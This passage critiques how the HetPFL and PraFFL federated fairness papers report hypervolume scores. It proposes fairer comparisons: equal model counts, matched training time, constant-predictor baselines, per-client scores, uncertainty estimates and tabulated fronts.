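The two scales are easy to confuse. A model with an error rate of 0.113 and a gap of 0.512 scores 0.580 with the reference point (1.1, 1.1) but only 0.433 with (1, 1). Moving the reference point from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1.1) raises the constant predictor's score on BANK from 0.883 to 1.081, so the earlier version's 1.1 is not much better than the later 0.895. No fixed formula converts a set's score from one reference point to the other, because the result depends on where the set's most accurate and fairest models lie.

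### What a fair comparison would report

A fairer test would give every method the same number of models. For example, researchers could train each baseline with ten fairness settings, choose ten models from HetPFL using validation data, and report the hypervolume of each set of ten on the test data. HetPFL's full set of 1,000 would still be worth reporting separately, because producing many models with little computation is one of its advantages.

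Training time matters for the same reason. The earlier version of the PraFFL paper states that PraFFL runs "much slower than other baselines", so comparing methods after the same amount of training time would show when the hypernetwork begins to give better results than the baselines.

The comparison should also include ordinary FedAvg, a post-processing method and a constant predictor. Researchers could add the constant predictor to every method's set, since any bank can use it without training, or they could move the reference point's error limit to the constant predictor's error rate, which is 0.239 on ADULT. With the second option, the constant predictor would score zero, and only models with lower error rates would add hypervolume.

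Papers should report a local score for each client. HetPFL's local average of 0.783 on ADULT could mean that both clients score about 0.78, or that one scores about 0.95 and the other about 0.62. With hundreds of clients, the lowest score and the average of the lowest tenth would also show such gaps, provided that each client has enough test data.

Neither paper reports the spread of its main scores over the three runs. More runs with different random seeds and data splits would help show whether HetPFL's lead of 0.003 on BANK is real. BANK has about 13,600 test records, so an error rate near 10% has a standard error of roughly 0.003 from the choice of test records alone. COMPAS has about 2,160, so an error rate near 35% has a standard error of about 0.01. Testing two methods on the same records gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them than these figures suggest, so researchers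 should calculate the uncertainty of that difference directly.

The most useful addition would be the fronts in numbers as well as plots. Ye and Tang plot the global fronts for all four datasets, and the plots show details that the hypervolumes don't, such as the break in the front on COMPAS. A table could list the lowest error rate each method achieves with a gap of at most 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, both at each client and on the pooled data. A bank that limits the gap to 5 percentage points could then see how many wrong decisions each method would make, which it can't work out from a hypervolume of 0.846.
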